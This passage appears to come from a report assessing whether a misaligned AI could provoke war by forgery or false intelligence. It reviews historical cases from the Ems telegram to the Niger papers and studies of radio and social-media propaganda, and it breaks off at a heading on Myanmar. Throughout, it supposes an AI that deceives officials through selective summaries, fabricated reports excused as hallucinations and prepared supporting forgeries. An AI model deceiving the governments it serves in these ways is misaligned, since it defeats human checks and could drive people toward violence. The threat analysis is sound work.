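An AI system working only through computer networks could forge a document or reword a real one, much as people have done in international crises. Most of these forgeries had less effect than their fame suggests. Of the well-known cases, only the telegram that Otto von Bismarck edited in 1870 can reasonably be said to have brought on a war.

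### The Ems telegram

That summer Prince Leopold of Hohenzollern-Sigmaringen, a relative of King Wilhelm I of Prussia, accepted an offer of the Spanish throne and then gave it up after France protested. On 13 July the French ambassador, Count Benedetti, approached Wilhelm at the spa town of Bad Ems and asked him to promise never to support Leopold's candidacy again. Wilhelm refused. One of his officials telegraphed an account to Bismarck, the chancellor, and let him decide whether to publish the news.

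Bismarck changed the meaning of the Ems Dispatch by shortening it, and he invented almost nothing. *Original and Edited Versions of the Ems Dispatch (July 13, 1870)* presents both texts. In the original, Wilhelm sent word to Benedetti that he now had confirmation of Leopold's withdrawal and so had nothing further to say. The published version left out the confirmation, so Wilhelm seemed to have answered the demand by refusing to see the ambassador again.

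In his memoir, which German History in Documents and Images reproduces, Bismarck recalled first asking the chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, about the army. Moltke preferred an early war because Prussia's advantage would shrink with time. Bismarck then told his guests that the text would reach Paris before midnight and have the effect of "a red rag upon the Gallic bull". He wanted France to attack first. Bismarck wrote this decades later and had reason to exaggerate his cunning, but France did declare war on 19 July, and the south German states sided with Prussia.

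Bismarck's edited dispatch offended readers in both countries. According to the notes to *Ems Dispatch, Bismarck's Edited Version (Page 1) (July 13, 1870)*, French readers concluded that Wilhelm had rudely rejected a sincere attempt to settle the crisis, while German readers saw an unacceptable ultimatum.

France could have checked the story easily, because Benedetti had been there and his reports to Paris did not describe an insult. When the deputy Jules Favre moved that ministers show parliament the dispatches, the majority rejected the motion.

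This crisis might have ended peacefully without Bismarck's edit, since Leopold had already withdrawn. But France had reopened the dispute by demanding a guarantee, and Bismarck and Moltke would probably have welcomed another chance for war. Historians still argue over how early Bismarck began planning for war. An AI system that condensed diplomatic messages for a government could copy his method, and an official who checked its summary sentence by sentence might find nothing false.

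### The Zinoviev letter

The Zinoviev letter of 1924 was aimed at voters, and its connection with war is remote. It supposedly came from Grigori Zinoviev, head of the Comintern, the Soviet organisation that directed foreign communist parties, and it scolded British communists for lacking revolutionary fervour. MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, received it from its officers in Riga on 9 October, according to PoliticsHome. It arrived as an English text in a telegram, and nobody in Britain ever saw an original.

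Ramsay MacDonald's Labour government had just lost a vote of confidence and was facing an election. The Foreign Office had a copy of the Zinoviev letter by 10 October and was preparing a protest to Moscow when it learned on 24 October that a newspaper would publish the letter the next morning. The Foreign Office then released its protest, which made the letter look authentic. The Daily Mail ran the headline "Civil War Plot by Socialists' Masters". The University of Warwick's *Russia and the British voter* records that Zinoviev's telegram calling the letter a crude forgery reached the Trades Union Congress on 26 October. The country voted on 29 October.

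After losing the election, MacDonald's ministers investigated the Zinoviev letter. They reported that they could not reach a conclusion, although they had seen evidence that forgery was common in Russian matters (*Cabinet committee statement on the authenticity of the Zinoviev letter, November 1924*, 1924, National Archives). The next government's committee declared the letter genuine. In the late 1990s the Foreign Office's chief historian, Gill Bennett, searched British and Soviet files and judged it unlikely to be genuine, but nobody has proved who wrote it.

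The letter's effect on the election is also disputed. The historian and Conservative peer Alistair Lexden (2024) argues that it helped drive nervous Liberals to the Conservatives, and the Liberals did lose 118 seats. Bennett replies in Engelsberg Ideas' *The enduring mystery of the Zinoviev Letter* that the Conservatives, reunited after a split over free trade, were always going to win, and that Labour gained a million votes. Both can be right, because the letter could have enlarged the Conservative victory without causing it. The new government dropped MacDonald's treaties with the Soviet Union, but Conservatives had opposed them before anyone saw the letter.

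### The Niger papers

The forged papers about uranium from Niger came much closer to a decision for war. In late 2001 and early 2002 a foreign intelligence service, widely believed to be Italy's, gave the CIA three reports of a deal to sell Iraq 500 tons of yellowcake, or processed uranium ore. One report contained what it called the "verbatim text" of the agreement. The CIA did not know that the service had taken the story from forged documents.

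The CIA sent a former ambassador, Joseph Wilson, to Niger in February 2002. A former prime minister told him he knew of no such contract, but said he had met an Iraqi delegation in 1999 and had thought it wanted to discuss uranium. According to *Niger Conclusions*, from a Senate committee's investigation, most American analysts thought the trip made the original reports more credible, while State Department analysts thought it supported their doubts.

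In October 2002 an Italian journalist took the documents themselves to the American embassy in Rome. A State Department analyst soon noticed an odd stamp on them. The same stamp appeared on an accompanying paper about a joint military campaign by several countries, including the old enemies Iraq and Iran. The analyst found this completely implausible. CIA analysts did not ask for copies until January because they believed they already had the full text.

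In early October the CIA's director persuaded the White House to cut the uranium claim from a speech by President George W. Bush because the evidence was weak. The claim returned in the State of the Union address on 28 January 2003, this time credited to the British government, and nobody at the CIA asked the White House to remove it.

The International Atomic Energy Agency received the papers in February and compared them with genuine letters from Niger's government. Its director told the Security Council on 7 March, in *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq*, that they were not authentic. The Robb-Silberman commission, which later examined American intelligence on Iraq, listed forged signatures, misspelled words and a reference to Wednesday, 7 July 2000, which was a Friday. The CIA accepted the finding in an internal memo of 11 March, *Iraq's Reported Interest in Buying Uranium From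 Niger* (2003). The invasion began nine days later, and the CIA recalled the three original reports in April.

The United States would probably have invaded without these papers. The main American intelligence estimate left uranium purchases out of its key judgments and relied more on other false evidence, and Congress authorised force within two days of the journalist's visit to the embassy. The invasion also went ahead after the papers were exposed as forgeries. The case is better evidence that a large intelligence service can fail to reject a crude forgery than that such a forgery can start a war.

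### A map for President Roosevelt

The case most like a misaligned AI's plot is a forgery by a third party that wanted to draw another country into a war. On 27 October 1941, while the United States was still officially neutral, Roosevelt told Americans in his *Address for Navy and Total Defense Day* that he had a secret German map. It showed 14 countries of South and Central America merged into five vassal states, one of which included the Panama Canal.

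The historian Nick Cull attributes the map to British intelligence officers under William Stephenson, who ran their operations in North America. In Mental Floss' *The Astounding Counterfeit Nazi Invasion Map You've Never Heard Of*, Cull says they based it loosely on real German maps and redrew the borders to upset as many people as possible. One member of the team recalled a plan to leave it in Cuba for the FBI to find, but the British apparently handed it over with a story about a raid on a Nazi safe house. Big Think's *A Map of Nazi South America (Forged by the British)* treats the British origin as very probable but unproven.

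A new American intelligence office, the forerunner of the CIA, gave Stephenson a better channel than a planted envelope. Most of the material it passed to the White House came from British sources, according to the historian Henry Hemming in Little (2020), *The Secret British Campaign to Persuade the US to Enter WWII*. An AI system that drafted most of a government's intelligence briefings would have a similar advantage.

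Nobody independent examined the map before the speech, and Roosevelt afterwards refused to show it to reporters. He may have doubted that it was real. Cull found that a draft of the speech described the map as "of undoubted authenticity" and that Roosevelt crossed the phrase out. If he suspected a forgery and used it anyway, the British gave a willing president a pretext rather than deceiving him.

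The map did not bring the United States into the war. A German submarine had killed 11 American sailors ten days before the speech, the navy already had orders to shoot on sight, and the House of Representatives had voted to loosen the neutrality law. Congress declared war on Germany only after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor and Germany declared war on the United States.

Hemming argues that the map contributed to that German declaration. Germany had formally denied on 1 November that the map existed, and Hitler, who knew it was a fake, was furious. On 11 December he accused Roosevelt of inciting war and falsifying its causes. But Hitler also wanted to encourage his ally Japan and was already fighting an undeclared naval war in the Atlantic, so the map was at most one grievance among several. If Hemming is right, a forgery can also start an escalation by provoking the government it accuses,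 which may assume that its accuser knows the evidence is fake and wants a war.

### The telegram that was real

Britain had earlier succeeded with the United States by using a genuine message. In January 1917 Germany's foreign minister, Arthur Zimmermann, instructed his envoy in Mexico to propose an alliance if the United States entered the First World War, with Germany helping Mexico recover Texas, New Mexico and Arizona. British codebreakers intercepted the telegram and gave it to the American government in late February, and newspapers printed it on 1 March.

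Many Americans suspected a British forgery, since Britain had an obvious motive and the proposal sounded absurd. American officials had better evidence than the public because they had found the coded message in a telegraph company's records in Washington, and an American diplomat in London had decoded it with British help. Zimmermann ended the argument on 3 March by telling a reporter that the message was genuine.

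A confession like this is convincing because it hurts the person who makes it. Denials are much less convincing, because guilty and innocent people both make them. Suppose a government thinks an embarrassing document is 60% likely to be genuine. If the alleged author would always deny writing a forged document and would deny writing a genuine one 95% of the time, a denial lowers the estimate only to about 59%. Zinoviev in 1924 and Germany in 1941 gained little by truthfully denying that documents were theirs.

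Zimmermann could have lied and gained the benefit of dismissing genuine evidence as fake, now called the liar's dividend. The United States declared war on 6 April, but it might well have done so without the telegram or the confession, because Germany had resumed unrestricted submarine attacks in February and sunk several American ships in March.

### Planted news in Qatar and Pakistan

Shortly after midnight on 24 May 2017, hackers posted a false report on the website of Qatar's state news agency. According to the report, the country's emir had called Iran a great Islamic power, spoken warmly of the Palestinian group Hamas and doubted that Donald Trump would last long as president. It said he made these remarks at a military ceremony, which he had in fact attended.

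Qatar announced within hours that hackers had planted the statements, but Saudi and Emirati broadcasters kept repeating them. On 5 June 2017, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Bahrain and Egypt broke off relations with Qatar and closed their borders, ports and airspace to it. In September, Kuwait's emir said that mediation had prevented military action, though the four states denied having considered any. The blockade lasted until January 2021.

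The Washington Post later reported that American intelligence officials believed the Emirates had arranged the hack, which the Emirates denied. If the officials were right, one of the blockading governments was behind the false report, and the case resembles Gleiwitz more than an outsider's plot. Three of the four blockading states had also withdrawn their ambassadors from Qatar in 2014 over many of the same complaints. The hack probably affected the blockade's timing and public justification more than the decision to impose it.

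In December 2016, Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Muhammad Asif, responded to a false story about an Israeli threat by reminding Israel, which Pakistan does not recognise, that Pakistan has nuclear weapons. The story had a much weaker source, an obscure website. It quoted Moshe Ya'alon as Israel's defence minister, but he had left that office seven months earlier, so a search for his name would have shown that the story was false.

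Israel's denial settled the matter within about a day. It was more useful than most denials because Israel was accused of making a public threat, and publicly denying a threat more or less withdraws it. A government accused of secretly preparing an attack cannot reassure anyone so easily.

### Did the truth arrive too late?

The forgeries that had an effect matched what their audiences already believed, and most came through a channel the audience trusted. In most of these cases, somebody had contradicted the story while there was still time to act.

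| Case | Early contradiction | Next major event | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ems telegram | Benedetti's reports to Paris | France declares war | About 5 days |
| Zinoviev letter | Zinoviev's telegram | British election | 3 days |
| 1941 map | Germany's formal denial | Germany declares war on the United States | 40 days |
| Niger papers | The IAEA's finding | Invasion of Iraq | 13 days |
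| Qatar hack | Qatar's announcement | Blockade | About 12 days |

In three of the five cases, the contradiction came from the accused party, whose word counted for little. The French government heard it from its own ambassador, and the United States heard it from an international agency whose finding the CIA accepted, but by then both governments were close to war and had other reasons to fight. Earlier exposure would not necessarily have prevented either war.

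As with staged attacks, exposing the deception could achieve more when an outsider is behind it. But these cases offer little evidence of how quickly the exposure would have to come, because none involved a leader who had to decide within minutes whether missiles were on their way.

### What cheap AI text and voices change

AI makes it easier to write a forgery that fits an audience's beliefs. A system could read years of a minister's speeches, find out what the minister fears and write a suitable document in the right language. If the minister didn't already have a fear it could use, the system would have to create one, which would take much longer. Johnson's essay for the Modern War Institute cites research suggesting that whether people accept a fake, even one that is easy to debunk, depends more on their existing beliefs than on their gullibility.

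Good AI text would also avoid errors like the wrong weekday in the Niger papers and the wrong minister in the Israeli story. This may help a forger less than one would expect, since both forgeries deceived someone despite their errors. The main effect would come later, when someone checks the forgery. With genuine letters from Niger to imitate, a system could have matched the layout and titles that helped expose the papers, and the IAEA might have needed longer. It could not have changed the fact that one of the two mines named in the reports was flooded and French authorities controlled the other.

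A forged document often doesn't need to be perfect, because its audience may never see it. MI6 received the Zinoviev letter as typed English in a telegram, the CIA received the Niger agreement as text in a report, and Roosevelt's listeners only heard about the map. Copying or summarising a forgery removes the stamps, signatures and paper that might expose it. Governments that rely on AI summaries would lose these clues more often, even if the AI was honest.

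Anyone can now write a convincing intelligence report, but getting it into an intelligence service's files still takes a hacker, an insider or a source the service already trusts. The people behind the Qatar hack needed only a few paragraphs, and the news agency's password mattered far more to them than the writing.

Voice imitation changes more, since recognising a colleague's voice is part of why people trust a telephone call. An outsider who can copy that voice gains some of the colleague's authority without breaking into anything. Human impersonators have done this in hoax calls to officials, but AI lets a plotter do it in many voices and languages. A copied voice does not supply the codes or satisfy the call-back procedures that a military command may require.

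AI can also shorten the time between a real event and a forgery about it. A system could forge an order within minutes of a border clash and, when the accused government denied it, produce a second document in which officials agreed to lie. AI has less influence over how long the other side can safely wait before responding.

Large numbers of forgeries would also make people doubt genuine documents. If a government published a real intercept like the Zimmermann telegram today, many more people would be ready to call it fake, and the government could not count on the author to admit it was genuine, as Zimmermann did.

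## How has false intelligence led governments to use force?

Forged papers like those from Niger become much more dangerous once a government's own intelligence service repeats their contents. Before intelligence reaches a leader, a collector usually records what an informant, a satellite or an intercepted message has supplied. Analysts then compare it with other evidence and form a judgment, which briefers take to the leader.

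Each of these people can stop a false report. The collector can test the source, the analysts can find evidence against it, the briefers can pass on doubts, and the leader can send someone to look. In the cases below, at least one check failed, or a check worked and the leader went ahead anyway.

### An informant the Americans could not question

In 1999 an Iraqi engineer, Rafid Ahmed Alwan al-Janabi, sought asylum in Germany. He falsely told German intelligence that Iraq was making biological weapons in mobile laboratories. American agencies knew him by the code name Curveball. The Robb-Silberman commission's report of March 2005 describes how American intelligence came to accept his story.

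The Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency circulated nearly 100 reports of Curveball's claims without trying to find out whether he was reliable. Germany would not let American officers question him. The one American official who met him before the war was worried that he seemed to have a hangover.

Analysts trusted Curveball largely because his account was detailed and technically plausible. Satellite photographs showed a wall across a route that he said vehicles used, but analysts explained the wall as Iraqi deception. They also thought other sources supported him. The Defense Intelligence Agency had already labelled one of those sources a fabricator, but that source's claims still appeared in the main American intelligence estimate of October 2002.

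That autumn a German official warned a senior CIA officer that Curveball might be making things up. The doubts never reached Secretary of State Colin Powell, who described the mobile laboratories to the UN Security Council in February 2003. CIA officers did not question Curveball until March 2004, a year after the invasion of Iraq, and the agency withdrew his reports two months later.

The United States had other reasons for invading, and the commission had no authority to investigate how policymakers used the intelligence. But Curveball's claims were much more important to the American case for war than the Niger papers. In 2011 he told the Guardian that he had lied to help bring down Saddam Hussein's government. If so, he is a rare example of someone without troops or a state behind him who helped bring about a war he wanted. But he was very lucky, because he began lying before the September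 11 attacks made an invasion likely.

### The intercepts that Washington did not see

On 2 August 1964, North Vietnamese torpedo boats attacked the American destroyer *Maddox* in the Gulf of Tonkin. Two nights later, the *Maddox* and a second destroyer reported another attack and fired at radar contacts. Their commander, Captain John Herrick, soon cabled that many of the reported torpedoes were doubtful. He blamed freak weather and overeager sonar operators, and suggested a complete evaluation before any further action. In later messages he sounded more confident that an attack had taken place.

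Officials in Washington put more trust in signals intelligence, which comes from intercepted communications. Robert Hanyok, a historian at the National Security Agency (NSA), later re-examined the intercepts in a study that the agency released in 2005. He concluded that there was no attack on 4 August and that the North Vietnamese boats were trying to salvage vessels damaged two days earlier.

Hanyok found that the NSA had left almost 90% of the relevant intercepts out of its reporting, and that the rest supported the story of an attack. In one translation, North Vietnam had lost two "ships", where another version had two "comrades". Hanyok thought the analysts had made an honest mistake, which agency officials then covered up. He found no sign that President Lyndon Johnson's administration had asked for the cover-up.

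Johnson ordered air strikes on North Vietnam within a day of the supposed attack. On 7 August Congress authorised him to use force in South-East Asia, with only two senators voting against. His administration had drafted a similar resolution months earlier, so the false report probably affected when the United States escalated more than whether it did.

Like Bismarck's edit of the Ems telegram, the NSA's reporting misled mainly by what it left out. Officials could notice similar omissions in an AI system's summaries only by checking them against all the intelligence collected, and governments buy such systems so that officials don't have to do that.

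### Moscow's warning to Egypt

The false report that most resembles provocation by a third party came from the Soviet Union. On 13 May 1967 it told Egypt that Israel had massed troops near the Syrian border and would soon attack Syria, Egypt's ally. Soviet officials passed on the warning through several channels, including a conversation in Moscow with Anwar Sadat, then the speaker of Egypt's parliament. The repetition may have made the warning more persuasive, even though every version came from the same government.

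President Gamal Abdel Nasser began to mobilise the next day and sent his chief of staff, Muhammad Fawzi, to Damascus to check the report. Syrian officers had no solid evidence for it, and aerial photographs showed nothing unusual. Fawzi reported this in Cairo, but the mobilisation went on. He later wrote that he began to doubt whether the supposed Israeli troops were the main reason for it. Arab rivals had been mocking Nasser for hiding behind the UN peacekeepers in Sinai, and the warning gave him a chance to recover his standing.

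Egypt then demanded that the peacekeepers leave and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli shipping. Israel attacked on 5 June. Egypt's response to the false warning had contributed to an escalation that helped persuade Israel to strike first.

Historians disagree about whether Soviet officials believed the warning, exaggerated it to protect Syria, or had some other purpose. Few think they wanted the war, which their allies lost in six days. The warning was plausible because Israeli leaders had been threatening Syria in public, and Israeli pilots had shot down six Syrian fighters in April. An AI system that a government trusted as much as Egypt trusted Moscow might not need forged documents, but it would have as little control over what happened next as Moscow did.

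### Two missile warnings that came to nothing

On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American air defence command showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Fighters took off, as did the plane from which the American president would command a nuclear war, though he was not aboard. Within minutes, officers had checked data from the satellites and radars that would have detected a launch, and found no sign of one. The false alarm occurred because data from a training exercise had got into the live warning system.

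On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He reasoned that the United States would not begin a nuclear war with only five missiles, and he distrusted the system because it was new. Ground radar also showed no missiles. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had probably caused the error. Petrov later admitted that he had been far from sure. He could not have launched missiles himself, and his superiors might have waited even if he had reported an attack.

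These alarms were far more urgent than anything Nasser or Johnson heard, yet neither government acted on them. In both cases, a second set of instruments could contradict the first within minutes. Nobody wanted these alarms to be true, whereas Curveball, the Tonkin intercepts and the Soviet warning all supported something that powerful people already wanted to do or say. Leaders also demand more proof before doing something that would probably destroy their own country than before ordering an air strike or a mobilisation.

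A hypothetical example shows how much the second set of instruments helps. Suppose a real attack comes on one day in 10,000, and a satellite system detects every attack but also raises a false alarm on one day in 1,000. After an alarm, the probability of a real attack is only about 9%. If ground radar that picks up 95% of real attacks then detects nothing, the probability falls to about 0.5%.

In a severe crisis, the same instruments are much less reassuring. If officers already think there is a 5% chance of an attack that day, the alarm raises their estimate to about 98%, and an empty radar screen then lowers it only to about 72%. In the earlier example based on Schelling's argument, a leader had a reason to strike first once the estimate passed 60%. Relations were bad when Petrov's alarm came, less than four weeks after a Soviet fighter shot down a South Korean airliner, but neither side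 was expecting missiles that night.

The protection also depends on keeping the instruments separate. Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* warns that spreading AI through nuclear command systems may create false confidence in the information leaders rely on in a crisis. If an AI system merged satellite and radar data into a single assessment, for instance, an officer in Petrov's position might see a confident conclusion and never learn that the radar had detected nothing.

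### The Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, a chatbot's mistake nearly led American forces to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the incident for CNN on 18 September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

An analyst at Special Operations Command gave a chatbot intelligence from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii about a Chinese ship's cargo manifest. According to Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026), the chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence from government databases and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. CNN could not establish whether the analyst had used a commercial or a government chatbot, and a former senior official said the two are not always very different.

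The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* recounts that the analyst missed the error and used AI again to put the finding into the standard format of an intelligence report. The formatting may have done as much damage as the original mistake, because commanders are used to trusting reports in that format and treated this one as accurate.

The military then prepared to intercept the ship. Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) quotes passages of CNN's story in which two sources say that armed personnel were getting ready to board. One of them and a third source say that military aircraft were already in the air. Officials looked into the report more closely only just before the operation was due to start. They discovered that AI had helped to produce it and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo, and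 they called the operation off. If a routine check prompted that closer look, the safeguards worked, though very late, but if it came from somebody's hunch, the next such report might get through.

The account rests on four unnamed people who spoke to CNN. Their number makes a complete invention unlikely, but they may have relied on the same colleagues or documents. CNN could not find out what the ship was really carrying. The Pentagon and the Pacific branch did not respond to CNN's questions, and The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) reports that US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, did not immediately respond either. After the story appeared, the Pentagon defended its "rigorous verification" of intelligence, according to Europa Press' *EEUU defiende su "verificación rigurosa" de Inteligencia* (2026).

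One of CNN's sources called the report "entirely false" and said that it "almost started a war". The first description seems fair, but the second is probably too strong. In 1993 the United States accused a Chinese ship, the *Yinhe*, of taking chemical weapons ingredients to Iran. The ship spent weeks stranded at sea before an inspection in Saudi Arabia found no such cargo. China was furious, but there was no fighting. In December 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that American special forces had boarded a ship in the Indian Ocean and seized military-related goods on their way from China to Iran. That did not lead to war either. A boarding during the Iran war would have been riskier, especially if someone had opened fire, but it would more likely have caused a diplomatic crisis than a war.

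The ship report is unusually direct evidence of what happens to a false statement after an AI system makes it. The analyst, the people who received the report and the commanders who began to act on it all failed to catch the error. The incident went through four of the steps that a plot must complete, which are access, fabrication, delivery and belief, and the military had nearly reached the point of using force. Nobody plotted the report, however, so it is not evidence that an AI system would lie to start a conflict.

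CNN's sources said that similar errors had happened before and that the military has no common guidelines for catching AI mistakes when it identifies and selects targets. Different parts of the government use different tools under different safety standards, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*. The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy nevertheless aims to give three million military and civilian staff access to leading models.

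Having a person read an AI's output may help less than it seems. Defense One (2026) describes research from Wharton in which people who used language models spent less and less time checking the results, and relied on the AI's judgment even when they knew it was wrong. The researchers called this "cognitive surrender". Analysts in a war have less time to check than volunteers in a study, though they have much better reasons to be careful.

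Human checks can also fail when no chatbot is involved. In late February an American missile hit an Iranian school and killed well over 100 people, most of them children. The Los Angeles Times reported that investigators had found two main failures. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describes these as a missed note from an analyst, which had identified the building as a school, and computer systems that did not share information. Critics blamed AI at first, but the sources in Albergotti (2026), *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, blamed people. An AI system trying to widen a war could cause a true report to be missed, as at the school, or a false one to spread, as with the ship.

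### Would a lie be harder to catch than a mistake?

The report about the ship was a mistake, so no one had prepared a second document to support it when officials questioned it, and the error was exposed. A deliberate deceiver could have prepared by planting a matching shipping record or intercept. It could also have chosen a claim that was hard to check in the time available, or one that the commander already half believed.

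Suppose three independent checks each stop 80% of false reports. A mistake gets past all three 0.8% of the time. A lie from someone who knows how to defeat two of them gets through 20% of the time, or 25 times as often. But mistakes are much more common than lies. If there were 1,000 mistakes and 10 lies, about eight mistakes and two lies would reach a leader. Most of the mistakes would be about something harmless, but a deceiver trying to start a war would lie only about the enemy.

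A deceiver who prepares for checks also creates more ways to be caught, because each additional forgery can go wrong and each break-in to a computer system can leave traces. Curveball's detailed account won over the analysts, but its details could also be checked, and a satellite photograph showed a wall that contradicted them. To fake a missile attack convincingly, a deceiver would have to falsify data from satellites and radars that different people run on different equipment.

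None of that would hinder an AI system whose users had already given it the classified data and asked for its opinion. It could have deliberately told the analyst the same thing about the ship. Anyone who caught the lie would probably have taken it for a hallucination, the usual name for a chatbot's invented claims, and kept using the system. Human liars rarely have such a good excuse. The Defense Intelligence Agency is supposed to stop using an informant once it labels him a fabricator.

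The best way to tell whether a system is trying to provoke a war or is merely unreliable might be to compare many of its errors. An unreliable system should sometimes make a rival look less dangerous than it is, whereas one trying to provoke a war would mostly exaggerate the danger. A bias from training could produce the same pattern, so the comparison would not prove intent. The military would also have to collect errors from all the tools its analysts use, including errors that somebody caught in time.

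## How much do radio and social media add to civil violence?

A false intelligence report only has to convince a few officials. In a civil war or a massacre, ordinary people may do much of the killing, so an AI system trying to cause one might have to influence thousands of them. Human propagandists have tried to influence that many people through radio and social media, and researchers have estimated how much violence this added. The main studies measured how many people joined a massacre that was already under way, or how many hate crimes people committed in a country with a working police force. None of them measured whether propaganda started a civil war.

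### Why the effect is hard to measure

Hateful media and violence tend to rise together even when neither causes the other. A terrorist bombing or an economic crisis can lead to more of both. Attacks also give propagandists something to talk about, and people who already hate a minority choose media that match their views.

Raw numbers can mislead. *Fanning the Flames of Hate* (Müller and Schwarz, 2019) examined 3,335 anti-refugee incidents in Germany between January 2015 and early 2017. About 95% happened in municipalities with at least one identifiable user of the Facebook page of the AfD, an anti-immigration party. But 80% of all municipalities had such a user, and big towns have more Facebook users and more crime.

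Researchers need differences in exposure to propaganda that are unrelated to existing hatred. They can't broadcast calls for murder to randomly chosen villages, so they look for cases where chance affected who was exposed, such as when a hill blocked a radio signal or a server crashed.

### Radio in Rwanda

On 6 April 1994, attackers shot down the plane carrying Rwanda's president. Extremists from the Hutu majority took over the government, and by late July soldiers, militias and civilians had killed at least 500,000 members of the Tutsi minority. The radio station RTLM, which Hutu hardliners had founded the year before, called Tutsis cockroaches and urged listeners to exterminate them.

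*Propaganda and Conflict* (Yanagizawa-Drott, 2014) estimates how many people RTLM drew into the killing in Rwanda. It uses software to predict where the station's signal could reach, then compares villages in the same district, adjusting for their altitude and distance from the transmitters. The remaining differences in reception depended mostly on whether a hill happened to block the signal. The paper measures participation by the number of people local courts later prosecuted, about 510,000 in all.

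A village with full RTLM reception had 62–69% more prosecutions than one with none. Few villages had full reception, so Yanagizawa-Drott attributed only about 10% of participation nationwide, or 51,000 people, to RTLM. The share was 29% for organised militia violence and 6.5% for other killings and assaults. Reception of the less extreme state station, Radio Rwanda, had no detectable effect, which suggests the content of the broadcasts mattered.

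Most of the added militia violence came from villages near those with good reception, perhaps because listeners went to the next village to recruit. The estimated effect of neighbouring villages' reception is imprecise, and the true effect could plausibly be only a quarter of the central figure.

In *Rwanda and RTLM Radio Media Effects*, the political scientist Straus doubts that RTLM started most of the violence or recruited most of the killers. The killing began early in some areas that its signal probably did not reach. The most inflammatory recorded broadcasts are mostly from mid-May or later, when most of the victims were already dead, but few recordings survive from the first month.

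Straus also surveyed 210 convicted perpetrators. About 85% of those who answered said radio had not led them to take part, and nobody named it as the main reason. Most said officials or groups of violent men had recruited them in person, at home, in markets or in bars. Prisoners may lie about their motives, but blaming the radio would have been a convenient excuse, and few did. Those who did blame it were more likely to have led the killing.

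These findings conflict less than they seem to. If RTLM accounted for 10% of participation, other causes accounted for the rest. Straus accepts that the station coordinated local leaders and encouraged some of the most violent men. Those men could then have recruited others face to face, which would also explain why militia violence spread to nearby villages. Good Authority's *Rhetoric and Violence in the Rwandan Genocide II* points out that an average effect can't refute Straus's main argument, that the broadcasts mattered only within a wider context of violence.

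Another problem is that reception may be a poor guide to who listened, as Danning (2018) argues in *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?* Many Rwandans listened in bars or at neighbours' houses, and may have carried radios to hillside fields where the signal was better than at home. One militia member spent his mornings listening to the radio on the roof of his shop, then climbed down and told people what he had heard. Danning also found that including radio reception in Yanagizawa-Drott's model did not help it predict the number of prosecutions in villages that weren't used to fit it.

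If people in villages with poor reception heard the broadcasts anyway, the comparison would probably understate RTLM's effect. Danning's prediction test is a more serious problem for the estimate, although a modest effect can be real and still add little to predictions when villages differ in many other ways. The location of the stronger transmitter is also uncertain, since Yanagizawa-Drott puts it on a mountain in the north-west, while a technician whose court testimony Straus cites put it in the capital. The 10% figure is best treated as a rough estimate.

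RTLM also spoke for the government after the coup, an advantage that an outside instigator would lack. Listeners learned that the state would not punish them for killing Tutsis and might treat them as enemies if they refused. Militias and soldiers made the threat credible by killing thousands of moderate Hutus. An AI system could forge similar government broadcasts, but people would soon find out whether the actions of the police and the army matched them.

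### Facebook in Germany and VK in Russia

Social media users in Germany had no such promise of impunity. Müller and Schwarz measured hostility to refugees across the country by counting each week's posts about refugees on the AfD's Facebook page. In weeks with many posts, attacks on refugees rose more in places where a larger share of people used the page. Between two cities whose use of the page differed as much as Bochum's and Hannover's, the difference in this rise was about 35% of the average rate of attacks.

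Outages provided a test of whether posts were contributing to attacks. The link between the two disappeared during nationwide Facebook outages and during hundreds of local internet failures. If attacks had merely been causing posts, an outage should have reduced the posts but not the attacks.

The measures of Facebook use are much weaker evidence than the outages. Müller and Schwarz could locate an average of only about eight AfD page users per municipality. They also estimated general Facebook use from fans of the chocolate spread Nutella, and found about five per municipality. Marginal Revolution's *Is Facebook causing anti-refugee attacks in Germany?* (2018) repeated the technology writer Ben Thompson's doubts about an early draft's use of this method. Schwarz told Euronews (2018) that the Nutella figure was meant only to give a sense of ordinary Facebook use.

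Weekly data also can't show whether social media adds attacks or just changes when they happen. A man who would have burned down a refugee home in June might do it in May because of what he read. Bursztyn, Egorov and colleagues raise this objection in *Social Media and Xenophobia* (2019) and study a longer period in Russia.

The researchers made use of an accident in the early history of VK, Russia's equivalent of Facebook. Its founder, Pavel Durov, was a student in St Petersburg, and the first users were mostly fellow students, who then brought in friends and relatives from home. So cities that happened to send more students to the university in Durov's years had more VK users for a long time afterwards. The researchers controlled for how many students each city had sent a few years earlier and later, in case people in some cities were keener on both university and social media.

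A 10% increase in users of VK, a Russian social network, led to about 22% more ethnic hate crimes between 2007 and 2015 in the cities where a nationalist party had done best before VK existed, but had no effect in cities where the party had almost no support. The increase was clearer for crimes with several attackers, which suggests that VK helped violent people find each other.

VK also seems to have changed attitudes. The researchers gave more than 4,000 people a list of statements and asked only how many they agreed with. Some lists included a statement of dislike for certain ethnic groups, so the difference in the average answers showed how common that dislike was without revealing who felt it. A 10% increase in VK users raised agreement with that statement by about 9.5%. People did not become significantly more likely to admit such views when asked directly, so a government relying on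 ordinary opinion polls might miss the change.

Müller and Schwarz found that after Donald Trump began campaigning for president, anti-Muslim hate crime rose more in US counties with many Twitter users. *A comment on "From Hashtag to Hate Crime"* (Akhtar, Hoang-Lee and colleagues, 2025) reproduced their main result, that one standard deviation more Twitter use was associated with 32% more hate crimes. The replication makes a calculation error unlikely, but it is weaker evidence that Twitter caused the difference.

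### What Facebook did in Myanmar

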